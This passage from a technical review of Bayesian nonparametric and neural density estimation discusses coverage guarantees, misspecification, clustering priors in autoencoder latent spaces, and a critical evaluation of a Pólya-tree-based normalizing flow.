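where $d$ is the depth of that tree and $v_n$ grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. The coverage tends to 100%, uniformly over densities that meet a condition like Giné and Nickl's. A refined version, which also limits how far the density's coarse and fine features may stray from the estimate, has coverage that tends to exactly the stated level. *Spike and Slab Pólya tree posterior distributions* gives honest adaptive bands for a related prior under a similar condition.

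These guarantees apply to specially constructed bands, not to a plot of the middle 95% of posterior draws. With 10,000 points and the paper's choice of $v_n$, the margin is about nine times the standard error of a bar of height 1 at the tree's finest level. The simultaneous band for the earlier ten-bin histogram had a margin of only 2.8 standard errors, but it ignored bias. In the paper's plots, the wide band contains all four test densities, but one plot per density is too few to estimate coverage. The theorems also assume a single variable, a density bounded away from zero, splits at midpoints and smoothness of at most 1. The condition on averaging error excludes the uniform density on the unit interval, because its averaging error is zero at every resolution.

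### What is proved for neural networks

The coverage theorem for neural networks described here concerns regression, where each data point includes a noisy value of the unknown function. In density estimation, the data include no such values and the function must integrate to one, so extending the theorem to that setting requires a new proof.

Several papers have established contraction in regression, beginning with sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, but their priors change with the sample size. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, removed that dependence for networks with one hidden layer of random width. Their single fixed prior achieves nearly the best rate for any smoothness up to 1. They use a fractional posterior, which gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below one.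 But this result also concerns only contraction, so the posterior's width could still be wrong.

Franssen and Szabó (2022) proved coverage in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*. They train a network on half the data, discard its last layer, and treat the outputs of the layer before it as fixed building blocks. They then put a prior on the weights that combine these blocks and compute the posterior from the other half. If the smoothness is known and the blocks are nearly orthogonal, meaning they overlap little, the credible ball has honest coverage once its radius is multiplied by a constant times $\log^3 n$. For $n = 50{,}000$ data points, $\log^3 n$ is about 1,270.

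The simulations needed less widening, but they did need some. Franssen and Szabó fitted two curves 1,000 times at each sample size and counted how often the 95% ball contained the true curve:

| Radius multiplied by | Curve 1, 1,000 points | Curve 1, 50,000 points | Curve 2, 1,000 points | Curve 2, 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no widening) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 89% | 93% | 83% | 0.3% |
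| $\log n$ | 95% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The ordinary credible ball never contained the truth. The factor in the middle row looked adequate on the first curve but failed almost completely on the second when there were more data, so a factor tuned on a few test functions may not work on others.

A credible band can miss the true density partly because the posterior treats the learned blocks as given, so it leaves out the error from blocks that cannot reproduce the true curve. Franssen and Szabó also describe a case in which the architecture alone determines the stated uncertainty. If the network's output is never negative, adding a single-node layer just before the output leaves the function unchanged. But the posterior then has only one weight to be uncertain about, and it becomes far too confident. Their orthogonality assumption is meant to exclude such cases.

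### When the model cannot contain the truth

The results so far assume that the prior can get arbitrarily close to the true density, but a model of fixed size often can't. In that case, De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, gave a condition on the prior under which the posterior accumulates around the densities in the model that are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

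Suppose the data follow a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and we fit a Gaussian with mean 0 and unknown variance. The closest Gaussian has variance 1 and a density of 0.399 at 0, where the true density is 0.707. As in the earlier example with a false mean, more data narrow the posterior but don't close this gap. With 10,000 points, the true density at 0 is more than 100 posterior standard deviations from the fitted one.

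The posterior's width is wrong even as a measure of uncertainty about the closest Gaussian. Kleijn and van der Vaart analysed this in a 2012 theorem, which *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (2022) restates with two information matrices. $\mathcal{J}$ measures the average curvature of the log likelihood, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures the average square of its slope. In large samples the posterior variance is about $\mathcal{J}^{-1}/n$, while the estimate varies between datasets with variance $\mathcal{J}^{-1}\mathcal{I}\mathcal{J}^{-1}/n$. These variances agree when the model is correct, because then $\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{J}$. In the Laplace example they are $2/n$ and $5/n$, so the 95% credible interval for the Gaussian's variance contains the best value, 1, in only about 78% of datasets. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave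 posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem that need no smoothness assumptions when the log likelihood and the log prior are concave.

*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews replacements for the standard posterior that give better inference when the model is misspecified. In the Laplace example, correcting the posterior's variance would widen the interval for the closest Gaussian's variance by 58% and restore its 95% coverage. But the interval for the density at 0 would still miss the true value in practically every dataset.

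## Can clusters and hierarchies be built into a network's latent space?

A credible band with the right coverage does not necessarily make a density easier to interpret. The trees and mixtures used in Bayesian nonparametrics are easy to interpret but work poorly in many dimensions. Neural networks can handle many dimensions, but their latent coordinates have no fixed meaning. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by putting a nonparametric prior on the network's latent space.

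Most of them start from the variational autoencoder. The lower bound on $\log p(x)$ that its training maximises can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution of codes for $x$. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct $x$ from its code. The second is a penalty for codes that stray from the prior $p(z)$. The usual prior is a single Gaussian, which pulls all the codes into one cloud. Under a mixture of Gaussians, a code near any one of several centres incurs little penalty, and the hope is that each centre will come to represent a category, such as one handwritten digit. In the standard version, which the tutorial *Clustering High-dimensional Data* (2026) describes, the analyst fixes the number of centres in advance. A Dirichlet process would remove that choice,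 and a tree would also arrange the categories from general to specific.

### The stick-breaking autoencoder

Nalisnick and Smyth (2016), in *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders*, used the stick-breaking construction of the Dirichlet process without its clusters. The code for each image is the list of stick pieces, with the usual Beta(1, $\alpha$) prior on each break. With $\alpha = 1$, the pieces have average lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The later latent units can stay near zero for an image that needs only a few, so the number of units in use varies between images.

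A computer cannot store an infinite list, so the encoder outputs a fixed number of pieces and the last one takes whatever remains. This truncation is harmless only if little remains. With $\alpha = 5$ and ten pieces, the last one gets 19% of the stick on average, instead of the 3% it would get in the infinite version. With fifty pieces, the last one gets about 0.01%.

The training objective is the one above, but computing its gradient requires writing each random code as a smooth function of the encoder's outputs and noise from a fixed distribution. Beta draws have no simple formula of this kind, so Nalisnick and Smyth used the Kumaraswamy distribution in the encoder. It has similar shapes and is easy to sample, since a draw is $v = (1 - u^{1/b})^{1/a}$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. With $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $u = 0.5$, the fraction $v$ is about 0.45.

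On handwritten digits, the new prior made the density worse but separated the digits better. The average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, was 98.01, against 96.80 for an ordinary Gaussian autoencoder. Classifying each image by its nearest neighbours in the latent space gave an error of 8.65%, against 20.96% for the Gaussian version. The same method on the raw pixels had an error of only 3.12%, so both latent spaces had lost some of the information that distinguishes the digits. The test shows only that neighbouring codes tend to share a digit, and doesn't show what any single unit represents.

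### Tree priors

*Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning* (Goyal, Hu and colleagues, 2017) uses a nested Chinese restaurant process, which repeats stick-breaking at every node of a tree. Each video has its own branch probabilities. If one branch at the root has probability 0.6 and half of that goes to a particular branch below, the path through both has probability 0.3. Each frame of a video follows one path, and its code is drawn from a Gaussian around the leaf at the end. Each node's centre is drawn from a Gaussian around its parent's centre, so neighbouring leaves tend to be similar.

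The tree is infinite in principle, but training uses a finite tree that grows and shrinks. A leaf splits when its codes are too spread out and is removed when it holds too small a fraction of the data. The researchers chose the thresholds for splitting and removal on a validation set. They ran one round of updates to the tree after each pass of network training.

The data were 1,241 training videos of 15 kinds of event. A pretrained image classifier turned each sampled frame into 4,096 numbers, and the autoencoder compressed these to 48. To score the tree, the researchers gave each leaf the majority label of its training frames and used those labels to classify new frames. Accuracy was 42.4%, against 39.1% for an autoencoder with an ordinary Gaussian mixture and 34.9% for k-means, a simple clustering method. These are averages over three runs with no stated spread. The tree was best on 8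 of the 15 events and clearly worst on two, parades and board tricks. Goyal and colleagues also report a better test log-likelihood than a single-Gaussian autoencoder, but their figure includes only the reconstruction term and omits the penalty for more informative codes, so it is not evidence of a better density.

*Hierarchically Clustered Representation Learning* (2019) suggests that clusters near the top of this tree may be harder to train, because the approximate posterior treats parent and child nodes as independent.

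Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery*, used a large binary tree of fixed size instead of an unbounded one. Each parent is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of its two children combined. In one dimension, equally weighted children with means 0 and 2 and variance 1 have a parent with mean 1 and variance 2. The researchers labelled the nodes after training, and their method outperformed earlier hierarchical methods on image datasets. For photographs, they added a second training objective that gives altered copies of an image similar codes, so the groups do not come from the prior alone.

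*Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (2026) describes training this network as equivalent to maximising category utility, the information that a cluster provides about its members' features. The derivation by Wang and colleagues does not show an exact equivalence, because it relies on several approximations and the objective also contains a term that limits how much information the code holds about the image.

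### A Dirichlet process mixture on top of a flow

*Deep Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a normalizing flow instead. The method first trains an ordinary autoencoder to compress each data point to ten features, then passes the features through a flow and fits a Dirichlet process mixture of round Gaussians to the result. Training alternates between two steps. With the flow fixed, a simulation redraws every point's cluster and every cluster's centre and width from their posterior, with no fixed limit on the number of clusters. Gradient steps then adjust the flow to make the features more probable while the clusters stay fixed. The density is exact, but it covers only the ten features, not the original images.

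They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with known labels and 1 for perfect agreement. On handwritten digits, a Dirichlet process mixture fitted directly to the autoencoder's features scored 0.397, and the flow raised this to 0.440. On three other datasets, the gains were between 0.01 and 0.04, and the paper gives no error bars. Training the autoencoder four times as long had a much larger effect, raising the score without the flow from 0.235 to 0.397, though an intermediate amount of training did worse than a shorter one.

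Others have developed each part of this approach. Echraibi, Flocon-Cholet and colleagues (2020), in *On the Variational Posterior of Dirichlet Process Deep Latent Gaussian Mixture Models*, derived closed-form updates for the cluster parameters, so only the networks need gradient steps. Zhang and Ma (2025), in *Fractal Flow*, put a topic model, which treats each item as a blend of topics, inside a normalizing flow and reported clusters in the flow's latent space.

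### What sets the number of clusters

*DIVA* (2023), which uses a Dirichlet process mixture inside an autoencoder, describes the number of clusters as determined by the observations. This can be checked against an experiment in *VampPrior Unleashed* (Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026), which built a Dirichlet process mixture with at most 100 components into an autoencoder and varied $\alpha$ on sets of 60,000 small images with ten known classes. The middle column below gives the average number of clusters the Dirichlet process itself would produce for 60,000 points, calculated from the earlier rule for how often a new point starts its own cluster.

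| $\alpha$ | Expected from the prior alone | Found after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 40.6 |
| 10 | 87.5 | 99.2 |

The trained model followed the prior closely up to $\alpha = 1$, found about twice as many clusters at $\alpha = 2$, and reached the limit of 100 at $\alpha = 10$. The analyst's choice of $\alpha$ therefore largely determines the number of clusters. Stirn and colleagues present $\alpha$ as a way to control this number. *Infinite hierarchical contrastive clustering for personal digital envirotyping* (2025) does the same, putting a stick-breaking prior on cluster probabilities without modelling a density. This control is useful, but choosing the $\alpha$ that gives ten clusters requires knowing that there are ten classes.

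The data do have some influence on how many components a model uses. On synthetic points from three well-separated clusters, Stirn and colleagues' model used exactly three of its 40 components, while two versions with equal weights used all 40. In their image experiments, the likelihood of an equal-weight mixture tended to rise as they added components, but agreement with the known classes peaked at 10 to 20 components and then fell. Picking the model with the best likelihood would therefore give too many clusters.

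Li and colleagues' priors also influence the results. For STL-10, a set of photographs with only 1,300 points per class, the prior on each cluster's tightness carries as much weight as 2,000 data points. For the digits, the prior probability that a point starts a new cluster was about one in 70 million, yet the clusters in their figures are numbered up to 25.

### Whether the clusters mean anything

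The scores against known labels show partial agreement at best, and individual clusters give the same impression. In Xu and colleagues' autoencoder with a Pólya tree prior, one leaf produces the digits 1, 2 and 7 and another produces 3, 5 and 8. In Wang and colleagues' tree for photographs, the parent of the car clusters also contains ostriches, apparently because they have similar silhouettes. Goyal and colleagues show a more convincing branch, in which frames of vehicles divide into cross-country driving and repairs, and repairs divide into bicycles and car wheels.

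Labels are an imperfect standard, since a cluster could be meaningful without matching any of them. A direct test would show people some members of a cluster and ask them to pick out new members from a mixed set. None of the three main studies ran this test. Goyal and colleagues' evidence of interpretability is a figure showing the frames closest to each node, which are the frames most likely to look coherent.

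A cluster that reflects the data should also reappear when the network is retrained. *Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports large differences between runs that vary only in their random starting weights. It criticises the common practice of reporting only the best run, and discloses that one of the models it pictures was selected from over 100 runs. *Simple, Scalable, and Stable Variational Deep Clustering* (2020) reports that the choice of training objective has little effect on this instability. To reduce it, the paper starts every run from an autoencoder already trained to reconstruct the data.

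However, pretraining can bias the clusters. When *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) switched to that kind of pretraining, most of its scores got 10% to 20% worse, and the paper notes that minimising reconstruction error need not preserve clusters. Individual latent units can also be unstable. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a score for how well each unit tracks one known factor ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across random seeds for one model, though it varied much less for other models.

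### How a flexible decoder can undo the structure

Even a perfectly stable cluster may not exist in the data. Suppose the data follow a single standard Gaussian, and the latent prior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The decoder maps each latent value to the data value at the same quantile. It sends $z = -2$ to −0.67 and $z = 2$ to 0.67, and shrinks the nearly empty gap between −1 and 1 to the interval from −0.03 to 0.03. The decoded data are exactly Gaussian, yet the model assigns −0.03 to the left cluster and 0.03 to the right one, each with odds of about nine million to one.

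Conversely, a model with a single-Gaussian prior can produce two separate groups of data if the decoder stretches the middle of its latent space. This is the identifiability problem again, since both descriptions have the same likelihood. The earlier theorem for Gaussian mixtures with piecewise linear decoders rules out exact ties of this kind, but a network with enough linear pieces can approximate the curved decoder closely, and a finite sample may not reveal the difference.

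Another failure is posterior collapse. If the decoder is powerful enough to model the data without the code, the encoder can output the prior for every data point. The penalty is then zero, and the cluster assignments carry no information about the data. Stacking layers of latent variables does not reliably produce a hierarchy either. In *Learning Hierarchical Features from Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) proved that such models don't take advantage of their layered structure under the variational training methods of the time. Their theorem is about stacked layers, not a tree of clusters in one latent space, so it does not directly apply to Goyal and colleagues' model.

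### Structure is not uncertainty about the density

All these models are Bayesian in some respect, but in each of them the posterior covers only some of the unknowns:

| Model | Has a posterior | Has a single fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nalisnick and Smyth | Each image's stick pieces | Encoder and decoder weights |
| Goyal and colleagues | Tree centres, each video's branch shares, frame assignments | Encoder and decoder weights |
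| Li and colleagues | Cluster assignments, centres and widths | Autoencoder and flow weights |
| Stirn and colleagues | Cluster shares, assignments, each image's code | Encoder and decoder weights, component centres and widths |

The posterior for a leaf's centre in Goyal and colleagues' tree gets narrower as more frames reach the leaf. If the variance of the codes around a leaf and the variance of leaves around their parent are both 1, the centre of a leaf with 99 frames has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. This calculation treats the codes as measurements, but another training run would put them elsewhere. With 60,000 images, the share of a cluster that holds 10% of them is known to within about 0.12 percentage points, given the network, but that share would double if another run merged the cluster with a neighbour of the same size.

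Disagreement between runs about the clusters also does not measure uncertainty about the density. In the two-cluster example, the model with two clusters gives every data point the same density as a plain Gaussian model, which has one. Conversely, ten runs could find the same ten digits while their decoders gave different densities to the images within each. Measuring that difference requires varying the decoder weights, through a posterior over them or repeated fits, and comparing the resulting densities.

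## What does a Pólya tree inside a normalizing flow achieve?

A Pólya tree has an exact posterior that takes little computation, but on its own it models many correlated variables poorly. Xu and colleagues use the tree as the base distribution of a normalizing flow, which transforms the data until a simple tree can describe them. The density stays exact. They report that this model, which they call a variational Pólya tree, fits data better than one with a Gaussian base, is easier to interpret, and provides a measure of uncertainty.

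### One tree for each latent coordinate

The flow turns each data point into latent coordinates, one per variable. A sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, then squeezes each coordinate into the interval from 0 to 1, and its derivative becomes one more factor in the volume term. Each coordinate has its own Pólya tree. With $L$ levels, the tree has $2^L - 1$ splits, which cut the interval into $2^L$ pieces, and every split has a Beta distribution for the share of the probability that goes left. For $D$ coordinates, the base density at a latent point $z$ is

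$$p(z) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{\ell_d}\prod_{j=1}^{L} Y_{d,j},$$

where $\ell_d$ is the length of the piece that contains the $d$-th coordinate and $Y_{d,j}$ is the share at level $j$ on the path to that piece. Suppose a two-level tree has a leftmost piece from 0 to 0.2, the first split sends 70% of the probability left, and the next sends 60% of that left again. The piece then holds 42% of the probability and has a density of 2.1.

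The cuts are random too, which smooths the jumps that fixed cuts produce. However, Xu and colleagues do not specify the distribution of the cuts, and the two parameters they count per split are only enough for the shares. The cuts need a separate distribution, because if each piece's length always equalled its share of the probability, the density would be 1 everywhere.

Using a separate tree for each latent coordinate keeps the model small. For a dataset with six variables, four-level trees need only 90 splits in total, yet together they divide the latent space into $16^6$, or about 17 million, boxes. However, the base distribution then treats the latent coordinates as independent, so only the flow can represent how the variables depend on each other.

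Xu and colleagues fix the tree's depth in advance at two to six levels. They acknowledge that a fixed depth may keep the tree from converging to the true density, and they rely on the flow to compensate. *Posterior consistency of Pólya trees for deconvolution under the linear model* (2026) uses a similar truncated tree, with a Beta(1, 1) prior at every split, but lets its depth depend on the amount of data.

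Training starts every split at Beta(1, 1). Each step draws random shares, computes the log density of the data, and uses its gradient to adjust the Beta parameters and the flow's weights together.

### Likelihood on tabular data

For tabular data, Xu and colleagues used a block neural autoregressive flow (Block-NAF), which passes each coordinate through a monotone neural network that depends on the preceding coordinates. They trained it on five standard datasets: household electricity use (POWER), chemical sensor readings (GAS), simulated particle collisions (HEPMASS), neutrino events (MINIBOONE) and small patches of photographs (BSDS300). They compared the four-level tree with a Gaussian base and with a learned histogram that has the same number of bins but no hierarchy.

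The table shows the average log-likelihood on test data. Higher is better, and a gain of 0.1 means a density about 10% higher at a typical point. The last two columns come from other papers. One gives the Gaussian-base result from *Block Neural Autoregressive Flow* (2019), which introduced the flow. The other gives the result for a flow built from splines (smooth curves joined end to end), as listed in *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* (2026).

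| Dataset (variables) | Gaussian base | Learned histogram | Tree, 4 levels | Tree, 6 levels | Gaussian base, original result | Spline flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (6) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GAS (8) | 11.01 | 11.00 | 11.92 | 12.20 | 12.06 | 13.09 |
| HEPMASS (21) | −15.06 | – | −15.01 | −13.94 | −14.71 | −14.75 |
| MINIBOONE (43) | −8.90 | – | −8.71 | −8.51 | −8.95 | −9.67 |
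| BSDS300 (63) | 156.33 | 156.98 | 158.59 | 162.72 | 157.36 | 157.54 |

The four-level tree beats the Gaussian base in the same flow on every dataset, though on HEPMASS and MINIBOONE the gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The six-level tree does better than the four-level tree on every dataset except POWER.

The Gaussian baseline is weaker than it could be. *Block Neural Autoregressive Flow* tried several network sizes and mostly got its best results with the largest, which had 40 hidden units per variable. Xu and colleagues used 20. Compared with the original results, the four-level tree does worse on GAS and HEPMASS, while the six-level tree ties on POWER and does better on the other four.

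They also claim the best results on every dataset except HEPMASS, but their comparison omits spline flows. *Neural Spline Flows* (2019) had already reported the best results of any flow on POWER, GAS and HEPMASS. On GAS, the spline flow beats the six-level tree by 0.89 nats, so it assigns a typical point about 2.4 times the density. The tree model is competitive on the other four datasets.

### Why a learned base fits better

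Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage over the histogram to the hierarchy, which lets the estimate for a piece with few data points also use data from the larger interval around it. This helps when data are scarce, as in the earlier example with ten points, but POWER has 1,659,917 training points, and a Beta(1, 1) prior adds the equivalent of two more. For a fixed flow, overfitting a 16-bin histogram in each of six dimensions would lower the test score by less than 0.0001. The observed gap is 0.05, so something else must explain it, perhaps the way gradient descent handles the two parametrisations or the noise from drawing random shares during training.

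By the same calculation, overfitting is unlikely to explain the six-level tree's lower score on POWER. That tree has only 288 more splits than the four-level tree and can represent nearly the same densities. It is more plausible that the deeper tree was difficult to train together with the flow.

The gain over the Gaussian base does not need a Bayesian explanation either. If we replace every random share and cut by a fixed value, each tree becomes a histogram on the interval from 0 to 1. A uniform base followed by a piecewise linear function of each coordinate gives the same density, so the tree acts as an extra layer of the flow. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) reported a similar gain without a posterior. Replacing the Gaussian base of a five-layer flow with a learned mixture raised the score from 0.14 to 0.30 on POWER and from 9.07 to 9.59 on GAS.

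A learned base is especially useful when the data form separate groups. A continuous invertible map cannot split a single Gaussian into separate pieces, so it leaves thin bridges of probability between the groups, whereas a tree base can start with almost no probability in the gaps. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) overcomes the same weakness with a base that learns to reject some of its own samples. In two-dimensional tests on a ring of eight clusters, two spirals and a checkerboard, Xu and colleagues found that trees gave visibly sharper boundaries than a Gaussian base, but they deliberately used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units. In the original Block-NAF paper's two-dimensional tests, a network with three layers of 100 units and a Gaussian base also separated groups cleanly.

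The tree takes little memory. On POWER, four levels add 180 parameters to a flow with 414,213. The tree adds more time than Xu and colleagues state. They say the flow takes at most 1.3 times as long with the tree as without it, but in their own measurements an epoch went from 90 seconds to 140 on GAS with six levels, and from 30 to 50 on handwritten digits with four.

### The image results

For images, Xu and colleagues use NICE, an early flow in which each layer shifts some pixels by an amount computed from the others. With four-level trees, they report 0.94 bits per dimension (lower is better) on the MNIST handwritten digits and 2.06 on CIFAR-10. They describe these scores as the best of any flow they compared and similar to those of recent diffusion models.

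The CIFAR-10 score is surprisingly low. Glow, a much more elaborate flow, scored 3.464 bits per dimension in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiment, and *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing Flows* lists 3.36 to 3.49 for several versions of Real NVP, a successor of NICE. The gap to Glow is 1.4 bits per dimension, or about 4,300 bits per image. The learned histogram in the same NICE network scored 2.57, so most of the apparent lead over Glow does not come from the tree.

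One possible cause is the conversion to bits, which depends on the units of the pixels. Measuring pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 256 lowers the score by 8 bits per dimension, and models that transform the pixels further need another correction. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* explains these corrections. Xu and colleagues cite it for the metric but give only the formula $-\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x)$, without the units. Their appendix also lists CIFAR-10 with 1,024 dimensions, although a colour image of that size has 3,072. The comparison between the tree and the histogram may still be fair, since both presumably used the same conversion, but the comparison with other papers needs checking.

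### What the uncertainty test measures

Xu and colleagues tested uncertainty with the mean squared standardized residual, described earlier. They compared the tree with dropout, which switches off random units at test time, and with a Bayesian neural network that has a Gaussian distribution for each weight. Both of these methods randomise the network's weights.

| Method | POWER | GAS | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
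| Pólya tree | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dropout | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Bayesian network | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

The formula compares one mean and one standard deviation per variable with the scatter of the test points, so it tests data spread. In the paper's interpretation, however, the tree slightly overstates its variance and the other two understate theirs.

A forecast of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every variable does better on the residual test than all three methods. It scores about 1.00 without any training, because the standard preprocessing of the tabular datasets subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A single Gaussian fitted to the data would also score about 1.00, since it has the right mean and variance for each variable. Yet that Gaussian's log-likelihood on POWER is −7.74, according to *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation*,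 while the four-level tree reaches 0.67. The Gaussian's density at a typical test point is therefore about 4,500 times lower, a difference the residual test cannot detect.

As in the earlier Gaussian example, the test also barely detects the width of a posterior. With 1.66 million training points, uncertainty about a variable's mean increases the forecast variance by less than a millionth. The tree's score of 0.92 means its forecast variance is about 9% too large, and this excess is an error in the fitted spread rather than a cautious allowance for limited data.

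Xu and colleagues also map the uncertainty on MNIST, pixel by pixel, by averaging the variances of the Beta distributions at the lowest splits. The map is brightest in the middle of the image, which they find reasonable because the digits differ most there. But those differences are variation in the data, which more images would not reduce.

The average is also not the variance of any density. In the earlier example with ten points, the two lower splits have posteriors Beta(10, 6) and Beta(5, 5), whose variances average 0.018. The variances of the four quarters' probabilities are between 0.005 and 0.014, because each probability is the product of the shares along its path.

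### What the objective does to the posterior

Whether the learned Beta distributions describe uncertainty at all depends on the training objective. Variational inference replaces an exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Its justification is that Bayes' rule itself solves an optimisation problem, a view that Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, take as their starting point. Among all distributions $q$ over the unknown $\theta$, the posterior is the one that minimises

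$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\big).$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. For fixed cuts and a fixed flow, the posterior of a share is a Beta distribution, so minimising the two terms together over Beta distributions would recover it exactly.

Xu and colleagues describe their objective in three different ways. In the main text, they minimise the negative log-likelihood and omit the penalty. In the training procedure listing, the loss is the negative log of a joint posterior density. In the passage on flows, they alternate exact updates of the tree with gradient steps for the flow. These procedures lead to very different posteriors.

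The first split of the ten-point example puts eight points on the left and two on the right. The log-likelihood of a left share $\theta$ is $8\log\theta + 2\log(1-\theta)$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.8$. Its average over any distribution cannot exceed that maximum, and equals it only if the distribution puts all its probability on 0.8. The average negative log-likelihood is 5.46 under the exact posterior, Beta(9, 3). It falls to 5.05 under Beta(80, 20), whose standard deviation is a third as large, and to 5.00 for a single point at 0.8. Gradient descent on this loss keeps narrowing the distribution, so the final width depends on when training stops. *The Usual Suspects?* (2019) similarly observes that if the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a single point, the data-fitting term is exactly the loss of an ordinary autoencoder.

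Averaging each point's density over the Beta distribution before taking the logarithm would also give a wrong answer. The loss would then depend only on the distribution's mean, so the data would not determine its width.

An entropy term in the loss, measuring how spread out the Beta distributions are, would prevent this collapse. Xu and colleagues argue that the loss already contains one, but the log-likelihood of the data does not, so the programmer has to add it. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the missing penalty is exactly the negative of the entropy, and including it gives a loss of 6.20 for the exact posterior, 6.87 for Beta(80, 20) and infinity for a single point. Xu and colleagues give the formula for the penalty between two Beta distributions in their appendix, and their autoencoder experiment includes a penalty.

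The loss in the training listing causes a different problem. Read literally, it contains the factor $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the parameters being trained, but omits the constant that makes this factor integrate to one. Since $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ are both below 1, training can lower the loss by reducing $a$ and $b$, which widens the distribution for reasons unrelated to the data. The likelihood has the opposite effect. For an even split of POWER's training points, and with the factor counted once, the two effects would balance near Beta(547, 547), whose standard deviation of 0.015 is about 39 times that of the exact posterior.

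The third procedure, exact updating, is the correct one for a given flow and only requires passing the training data through the flow and applying the usual counting update to each split. For POWER's first split, the standard deviation is at most 0.00039 with the training points and at most 0.00035 with all 2,049,280 points in the dataset. However, Xu and colleagues say in their implementation details that they optimise the Beta parameters by backpropagation, which suggests that one of the other two losses produced the published results.

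*Greedy Empirical Bayes for Density Estimation* (Sha, Yu and Fong, 2026) estimates a density without a neural network, by dividing the data space into boxes and counting the points in each. The counts give an exact posterior for the probability of each box. To choose the boxes, the method repeatedly makes the cut that most raises the probability of the data, and stops when no cut raises it. In the ten-point example, if the prior carries the weight of two data points, a cut at 0.5 raises the probability by a factor of 2.07, so it qualifies. On 100,000 points in two dimensions, the method chose 49 boxes in 0.1 seconds and came closer to the true density's test score than a regular grid of 49 boxes did. Its posterior treats the chosen boxes as given, so it leaves out the uncertainty about where to cut. But a person can read the boxes, because they are defined in the original variables.

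### The flow's weights have no posterior

Even with exact updates, the tree's posterior would cover only a small part of the model. On POWER, the four-level tree has distributions for 90 shares, while the flow's 414,213 weights each have a single fitted value.

On BSDS300, an uncertainty band from the tree alone would be far too narrow, because it leaves out most of the variation between training runs. Suppose a four-level tree gives each of its 16 pieces about the same probability. With a million training points, the exact posterior for one piece's probability has a relative standard deviation of about 0.4%. Combining 63 independent coordinates brings the uncertainty in the base density to about 3%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the whole training five times, however, the average test log-likelihood had a standard deviation of 1.02, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in the density at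 a typical point.

Retraining the flow also changes what the tree describes, because a second flow would send different data points to each side of a cut. Retraining an autoencoder likewise changes what its cluster centres describe.

### What a person can read from the tree

Xu and colleagues suggest that a user can follow the tree from coarse to fine to find where the model puts its probability. This is true in the latent coordinates, but the cuts can be hard to interpret in the data. In the earlier two-dimensional flow, with $x_1 = 2u_1$ and $x_2 = e^{u_1}u_2 + u_1$, they are still easy to understand. If each latent coordinate has a tree with its first cut at the midpoint, the first cut on $u_1$ separates positive from negative $x_1$, because the sigmoid sends 0 to 0.5. The first cut on $u_2$ separates points with $x_2 > x_1/2$ from the rest. In a trained Block-NAF, the boundary for a single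 cut can depend on many variables through hundreds of thousands of weights.

Their first evidence for interpretability comes from blending digits. They decoded points along the straight line between the latent coordinates of two images. With the tree, the path from a 0 to a 3 passed through a recognisable 1, and the path from a 9 to an 8 passed through a 3. They infer that the node for 1 lies between those for 0 and 3, but no node corresponds to a digit, because the model has 784 separate trees, one per latent coordinate, and each node is only an interval of its coordinate. Straight lines in a flow's latent space also have no fixed meaning, as the earlier rotation and twist examples showed. The evidence is a selection of pictures, and they give no score for how meaningful the intermediate images are.

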